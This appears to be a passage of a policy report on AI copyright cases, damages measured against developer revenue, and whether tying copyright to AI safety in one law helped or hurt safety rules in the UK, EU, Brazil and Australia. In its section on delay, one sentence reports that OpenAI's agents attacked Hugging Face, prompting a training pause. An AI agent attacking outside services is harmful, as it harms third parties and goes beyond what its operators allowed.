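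The decision against Ross was the first by a federal appeals court on AI training, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains. Ross had trained its search tool on questions drawn from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions, and planned to compete with Thomson Reuters' own service. The court counted damage to the market for licensing training data as a harm, and rights holders want other courts to do the same. But the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, and did not rule on generative AI. Their rulings also don't bind courts in New York or California, where the main suits against frontier developers are.

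Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, predicts that judges will avoid ruling against training itself. He argues that the longer a case lasts, the more money depends on the current practice and the harder it is for a judge to disrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, the Times' case advanced from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled. Although Wilf-Townsend says he tends to hope that the fair use side wins, the Ross decision fits his prediction. The judges ruled against a company that had been closed for more than five years, so no investment depended on the outcome.

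European courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it learned from. The Munich court held that lyrics stored as probabilities are still reproductions, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. The High Court in London ruled for Stability AI, whose image generator had trained on Getty's photographs, on the equivalent question. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* notes that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal that point.

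If the Munich view prevails, a court could more easily order a developer to withdraw a model. The lyrics judgment itself covers only nine songs and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already superseded. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. A developer could respond to a ruling along those lines by filtering its chatbot's answers, without training any less.

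### The damages in days of revenue

Anthropic's settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*). The table compares the settlement total with what a court could have awarded for the same number of works, and expresses both in days of Anthropic's revenue at two dates. In August 2025, shortly before the settlement, the company said it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year. By the end of July 2026, the rate had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

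| Award per work | Total for 500,000 works | Days of revenue, August 2025 | Days of revenue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum) | $375 million | 27 | 2 |
| $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion | 110 | 8 |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $15 billion | 1,095 | 84 |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $75 billion | 5,475 | 421 |

The largest possible award would have equalled 15 years of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2025 rate. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) put the company's potential exposure in the tens of billions of dollars. Damages could well have bankrupted a frontier developer at that time if the authors had refused to settle and a jury had been severe. A year later, the same award would have been painful but perhaps survivable. The legal range of damages for each work stays the same while developers grow, so the threat weakens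 with every year the courts take to decide. Even so, a company with heavy costs may struggle to spare even eight days of revenue.

Obeying the Anthropic ruling would cost even less. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, doing so for seven million books, about as many as Anthropic downloaded, would cost $140 million. That equals ten days of Anthropic's revenue in August 2025, and less than one day's in July 2026.

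A mass claim by newspapers could be far larger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* warned that the Times' suit could lead to penalties of more than $2.4 trillion, and that OpenAI might have to withdraw and retrain its models. That figure is the $150,000 maximum multiplied by about 16.2 million works, so it is a worst case. For the 10.8 million works now at issue, even the $750 minimum per work would come to $8.1 billion, over five times what Anthropic paid. OpenAI could reduce the total by arguing that each day's newspaper is a compilation, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work.

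The plaintiffs may not want a ruinous award, because a publisher that hopes to sell licences for years needs OpenAI to stay in business. The digital-rights group EFF, which thinks developers have the better legal argument, calls the litigation "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations".

### Substitutes for copyrighted works

If works became expensive or unavailable, developers would look for other data, such as text that anyone may legally use. In June 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and several universities released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it, each with seven billion weights. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with similar amounts of computing. Developers can therefore build a useful model without unlicensed books.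 But the experiment doesn't settle whether open text would be enough for a frontier model. Llama 2 was already two years old, and the larger of the two training runs used two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta had used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024.

Developers need new sources of training text even if they win every copyright case. Lawfare cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that, on current trends, training will use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is training text written by existing models. A commenter on the forum post *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines* argued that lawsuits speed AI up very slightly by making work on synthetic data more urgent, and thought that a somewhat smaller dataset would make a difference of a few hours' training. Nobody has measured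 either effect, and the estimate of a few hours assumes that developers would lose only a little data. Synthetic data also raises a legal question, since the model that writes it may have learned from the disputed books.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, software checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires problems and a reliable checker but does not require novels, although developers usually begin with a model already trained on a great deal of text.

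In the discussion about funding artists, one participant worried that a shortage of text might push developers towards a riskier kind of AI. Systems that learn by predicting text seemed to this participant much more benign than agents trained mainly by reinforcement, which need less copyrighted data. Others replied that developers were likely to combine the two methods anyway, and they now do. The objection still matters to anyone who wants to use copyright to slow AI development, because limits on text alone leave developers largely free to train agents.

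### Training in another country

A copyright claim can fail because of where a model was trained, as Getty's case shows. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability didn't deny copying the photographs, but its witnesses said all the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. Getty dropped the training part of its claim. Stability benefited from its limited records, which had made it hard to reconstruct what happened where.

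Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that allow copying for data analysis, including by companies, subject to some conditions. A developer that lost a copyright case in the United States could rent computers in either country to train its models.

The Munich court tried to close this route in the Suno case. It held that training in the United States was no excuse when Europeans could use the product, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on the American fair use doctrine and found that Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. If the ruling survives appeal, developers might have to buy licences or leave the German market, and most would probably buy licences. The ruling wouldn't affect a model that a company trains abroad and uses only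 inside its own laboratory, which is a serious gap for AI safety advocates, who worry about such models too.

### The advantage to the richest companies

Licensing costs are hardest on developers with the least money. HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title. At that price, excluding the publisher's share, licensing 500,000 books would cost $1.25 billion, about a week of Anthropic's revenue in July 2026. A university group with $5 million could license 2,000 books.

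Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won’t Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* (2025) argues that licensing costs will almost certainly not prevent new platforms from emerging. That is plausible for companies that adapt an existing model or need to license only a small, specialised collection. It is less convincing for newcomers training a general-purpose model from scratch, although the cost of computing power would already exclude most of them.

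Having fewer frontier developers could be good or bad for safety. A government can inspect three companies more easily than thirty, and three can more easily agree to slow down. But those three would have more money for lobbying, and academics who study dangerous behaviour by training their own models would have to use open text or ask a developer for access. Safety advocates who mainly fear a race might accept these drawbacks, while those who fear concentrated power have good reason not to.

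### Delay and safety practice

Suppose a court forbids one frontier developer to train on unlicensed works, and the developer needs six months to obtain licences. Its safety researchers could use the time to finish tests they would otherwise have rushed. But the company could also use it to install chips for a larger training run, while its competitors catch up. When the order ends, it might cut testing short to regain its lead. A precedent that applied to every American developer at once would avoid some of this pressure, but foreign competitors could still continue.

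OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the delay was connected to a safety problem. A copyright injunction would end once the developer had licences, whatever its safety tests had found. Advocates who expect catastrophe within a few years may still value any delay, because it gives governments time to act. For them, copyright is worth supporting only if a court is likely to rule against training soon, and the slow pace of the Times' case makes that doubtful.

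Restricting training data can make a model safer when someone chooses what to remove for that purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training and found that the resulting models were much harder to retrain for misuse. Copyright law would instead restrict data according to who owns it. A licensing rule might keep some virology papers out of a model because a journal publisher owns them, but the developer could buy a license, and many other virology papers are free to use.

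A lawsuit could directly improve safety practice if the plaintiff asked for safety measures. Warner's settlement with Suno showed that a private agreement can impose conditions on what a developer releases. Authors in a class action would find this difficult, since the judge must decide whether a settlement is fair to the whole class, and many members would object to giving up money for tests of a model's pathogen risks. The New York Times is suing on its own behalf, so it has more freedom. It could accept a smaller payment from OpenAI in return for independent safety audits, though it would be giving up money for a measure that doesn't protect its articles. Nothing in its public statements about the case suggests that it plans to do this.

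## What happens when copyright and AI safety share one bill?

The European Union has put copyright and AI safety in the same law, Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that covers both, and British ministers promised one that never appeared. Senator Blackburn's draft in the United States also combines them. Australia's government kept the subjects apart, giving creators what they asked for but refusing mandatory safety rules. In these cases copyright seems to have slowed safety measures slightly more often than it helped them, but other causes explain much of what happened.

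### United Kingdom: a short safety bill becomes a long one

The Labour government elected in 2024 at first planned a short bill on large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. The bill would have required companies to submit their systems to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to TechMarketView (2025). AI safety advocates had sought similar outside testing in California.

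Ministers began to delay the bill before copyright was a reason for doing so. *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), published in March by the law firm Lewis Silkin, attributed the delay to geopolitics. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, and Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

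Creators were meanwhile fighting over a different bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly concerned other uses of data. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led an attempt to add a duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The government preferred to publish an assessment and a report on copyright after the bill became law. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025) describes how the two houses then passed the bill back and forth. The Lords voted for disclosure on 12 May, and the Commons removed it two days later. The Lords rewrote the amendments to meet the Commons' objections and put them back, but the Commons rejected them again on 22 May. By then disclosure was the only issue holding up the bill, which became law in June without Kidron's duty.

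Early that month, before the fight was over, The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported that the government would delay AI legislation again. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted one large bill on safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. TechMarketView thought this could mean waiting until May 2026.

So it was Kyle who linked the two subjects, in a way neither movement had asked for. Kidron's supporters wanted disclosure at once, in a bill that was nearly finished. Safety advocates had expected a testing duty within months, but it now had to wait for a settlement on copyright. The promise was most useful to ministers, who could tell the Lords that they would address copyright later.

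Fifteen months after that announcement, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Creators had won one concession in the meantime, but safety advocates had won no equivalent. The government had once favoured a copyright exception that would let developers train on works unless the owners objected, but it dropped that preference in its 2026 report on copyright and AI. Report's *Blanchett, Winslet and McKellen call for action against 'malicious' AI deepfakes* (2026) attributes the change to widespread opposition from the creative industries.

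### Equity's letter on personality rights

In November 2026 the performers' union Equity published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. More than 6,100 people signed it, including Olivia Colman and Emma Thompson, according to Global News. They asked for "personality rights" over a person's voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. Equity wants a property right, so that people can license their likeness, and a personal right to object to replicas they haven't authorised.

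John Enser, a copyright lawyer at the firm CMS, said British law gives performers "no direct protections" against replicas, according to Report.

Besides actors' incomes, the letter mentions sexualised videos of women and deepfakes of politicians, and it asks for rights for every member of the public. But the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* contain no request for safety testing or for the comprehensive bill that ministers had promised. Stephen Fry signed the letter a year after he signed the call to ban superintelligence, so an actor can support both causes while his union asks the government for only one.

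The culture department says it will open a consultation by the end of 2026 on digital replicas and how to protect "legitimate innovation". If ministers then legislate on likeness alone, performers will have one less reason to press for a combined AI bill. TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action* gives them another reason to stay interested in AI regulation. It supports the new rights but argues that they would be worthless without enforcement, and that large technology companies are mostly beyond British regulators' reach. Safety advocates would face the same enforcement problem with any testing duty.

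### European Union: one law, separate chapters

The EU's AI Act covers both copyright and AI safety. Developers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most advanced models also have safety duties. A voluntary code of practice shows companies how to meet both sets of duties.

The code is divided the same way, with separately authored chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,400 participants, including companies, academics, campaigners and rights holders. A publisher could therefore press for changes to the copyright chapter without having to agree with a safety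 researcher about the safety chapter, and vice versa.

Rights holders objected at every stage. After the second draft, a coalition complained in a letter on the website of the magazine publishers' association EMMA that the text was moving further from the Act's aims on transparency and copyright. In STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, they said of the March 2025 text, "we cannot support it". In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they formally rejected the final code, the accompanying guidelines and the template for training-data summaries, which doesn't require a list of individual works. A longer version of the statement, from European Visual Artists (2025), calls the result "a missed opportunity".

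Critics of the safety provisions also objected that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent into an appendix of voluntary measures. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups asked the Commission to reverse this. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published after the final version, was more favourable. It spoke of "progress made" but pointed out that models already on the market had two more years before the rules applied. These groups mainly defend human rights, so their opinions are a poor guide to whether the safety chapter would prevent a catastrophe.

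Copyright did delay the safety chapter somewhat. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes this partly to how hard it was to find copyright terms that both developers and the creative industries could accept. The safety chapter came out on the same day as the copyright chapter, so it was delayed too. But the delay did little harm, because the Act's duties didn't start until 2 August.

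The separate chapters also let companies choose which parts to sign. Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission (2025). xAI must still follow the Act's rules on copyright and transparency, but has to show its compliance in some other way. Five months later it sued California over a law on training-data summaries. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have refused to sign any of it, and the Commission would have lost xAI's promise on safety. xAI might also have signed everything to avoid devising its own proof of compliance.

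### Brazil: the copyright chapter survives

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco proposed, is the clearest example of creators campaigning for a broad AI law. According to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, sets strict rules for uses such as medical diagnosis and border control, and bans some systems, including autonomous weapons. Most of these rules concern how people use AI, not whether a frontier developer can control its models.

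The copyright chapter is stronger than the European one. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the owners, who could negotiate individually or collectively. Owners could also forbid the use of their works, except for noncommercial research by universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that payment would depend partly on the developer's size and on how much its product competes with the original work.

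In the second half of 2024 the singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright rules, and other artists took up the campaign. Industry was lobbying too. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that on 28 November Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the bill, weakened the duties for high-risk systems. At the request of the national industry confederation, he also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs. The copyright chapter stayed in. CISAC, the international body for authors' royalty societies, reports in *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* that a speaker at the celebrations praised Gomes for protecting it.

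The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Musicians celebrated with good reason, since they had won payment, disclosure and protection for voices and images. Their campaign may have helped the bill pass, but it did not save the safeguards for other people, which the bill had lost two weeks before the vote.

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has had the bill since March 2025. Its president, Hugo Motta, promised a June 2026 vote, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026), but on 9 June he postponed it. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) gives his reasons: the deputy in charge, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, hadn't finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate, which must approve any changes. Motta didn't mention copyright.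 The following month Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

By then, though, the copyright provisions had created opposition to the bill. An opinion article, Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude podem 'emburrecer' no Brasil* (2026), argued that developers would have to retrain their models on smaller, approved datasets to operate legally in Brazil, leaving Brazilians with an old, provincial version of ChatGPT while everyone else used the latest one. The article accepted that artists deserve protection but preferred a system that lets them opt out. It did not criticize the bill's rules on dangerous uses.

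The bill's copyright provisions have also attracted some of its most active supporters. In August a culture ministry official, Marcos Alves de Souza, told a congressional advisory council that the media would suffer if the bill failed, according to Clic Portela's *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*. On 3 November a São Paulo court barred Meta from using news organisations' material without permission. Folha de Pernambuco's *Proibição da Meta de usar material jornalístico impulsiona debate* reported that politicians saw the ruling as a reason to act quickly. One party leader in the Chamber wanted a vote before the end of the year, and aides to President Lula described payment for protected works as the bill's main advance.

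Ribeiro, who is writing the Chamber's version, has used arguments from both movements. He promised to make it explicit that developers must pay for works at every stage, including training. A week later, at a summit in Brasília, he said leaders of large AI companies were worried about losing control of the technology, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). A politician who cares about both subjects could be valuable to safety advocates, but his specific promise was about payment, and he mentioned loss of control only as a general reason to regulate.

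The bill may not pass soon. On 5 November the Chamber's records still showed no report from Ribeiro and no date for a vote. When Motta listed the Chamber's work for the last three weeks before the summer recess, he named the budget but not the AI bill, according to Veja's *As prioridades de Hugo Motta na Câmara até o fim de 2026* (2026). The next day the Chamber approved a different bill, which would bring large technology companies under new competition rules. Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs* reports that the government proposed the competition bill in September 2025, six months after the AI bill reached the Chamber. So deputies are willing to regulate these companies, and something particular to the AI bill is holding it up. Copyright is one possibility, but the bill also affects hospitals, banks and many other users of AI.

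### Australia: two decisions, both against new law

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Complete Music Update's *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception* (2025) explains that the exception would have let developers train AI on copyrighted material without paying. Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception* reports that the Tech Council and the Business Council of Australia wanted the change.

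Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out on 26 October. The record labels' association, ARIA (2025), said the decision kept "consent, control, and compensation" at the heart of copyright. The government also asked its reference group on copyright and AI to look at paid collective licensing, according to Mallesons' *Creators first* (2025). Creators therefore kept the law they wanted and might get a new way to be paid.

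Safety advocates did less well. The government had been considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in its National AI Plan that December it chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

Australian ministers left the law as it was in both decisions. That suited creators, because existing copyright law already required permission, and it disappointed safety advocates, because no existing law required the guardrails. The decisions therefore don't show that ministers care about musicians and not about safety. Australia also didn't link the subjects in one bill, so it is useful mainly as a comparison with the countries that did.

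### Does linking the subjects win votes or lose them?

| Place | How the subjects met | What creators obtained | What safety advocates obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers promised one bill on both | No disclosure duty; government dropped its preference for a training exception; consultation on replicas promised | No frontier AI bill |
| European Union | Separate duties in one Act, separate chapters in one code | A copyright chapter and data summaries that rights holders think too weak | Binding duties for the most advanced models, with a chapter on how to meet them |
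| Brazil | One bill with a copyright chapter | Payment and the power to refuse, in the Senate's text only | Weakened rules on high-risk uses, in the Senate's text only |
| Australia | Separate decisions | No training exception; talks on licensing | No mandatory guardrails |

Brazil provides the best evidence that copyright provisions win votes for an AI bill. Artists campaigned for a broad AI bill, the Senate passed it, and two years later politicians were citing payment for creators as a reason to complete its passage. But the Senate used a symbolic vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, so nobody can count the senators whom the artists won over. The weakening of the bill's high-risk rules also shows that those votes might not help safety advocates much, because a senator who supports a bill for its copyright chapter has no reason to defend the other chapters when industry attacks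 them.

There is more evidence that copyright adds opponents or delay. It held up the British data bill for weeks and the European code for up to two months, and in Brazil it gave critics a reason to oppose the whole AI bill. Most of these delays were short, but in the longest, the British safety bill disappeared. That delay began when ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. Copyright gave them another reason to wait, though they might have shelved the short bill anyway.

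Linking copyright and AI safety in one bill may therefore make no difference. Australia kept the subjects apart and still adopted no mandatory guardrails. The EU combined them and adopted binding safety duties, probably because its lawmakers already wanted to regulate AI broadly. Each government's general attitude to regulation could alone explain these results.

Whether a movement was seeking a new law or defending an existing one seems to matter more. Creators succeeded in Britain and Australia when they asked governments not to weaken copyright. British creators lost when they asked for a new disclosure duty, and safety advocates usually lose when they ask for new duties too. Brazil's Senate is the main exception, but its text isn't law. Creators' success at blocking bad proposals may therefore be of limited use to a partner who needs a new law.

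Safety advocates who are offered a combined bill could reduce the risk by asking for separate chapters, as the EU has, so that a company disputing one chapter must still obey the others. They could also ask for separate starting dates, so that a dispute over payment doesn't delay incident reports. Neither precaution would help if a government decided not to introduce a bill.

Four cases can't settle the question, and these four are less alike than they look in the table. Only Britain switched from a safety bill to a combined one, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but too much else changed in the same months for that comparison to be reliable. The safety rules also differ between countries. Brazil's mostly cover discrimination, medical errors and similar harms, and the Brazilian organisation that protested when senators weakened them works on data protection. Ministers may also be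 more likely to combine subjects when a bill is already in trouble, which would make combining them look more harmful than it is.

Brazil could provide better evidence if the Chamber of Deputies held separate recorded votes on the copyright chapter and the rules on high-risk systems. Researchers could then see how many deputies supported payment for artists but voted against the safety rules, and whether the artists' organisations had asked them to support both.
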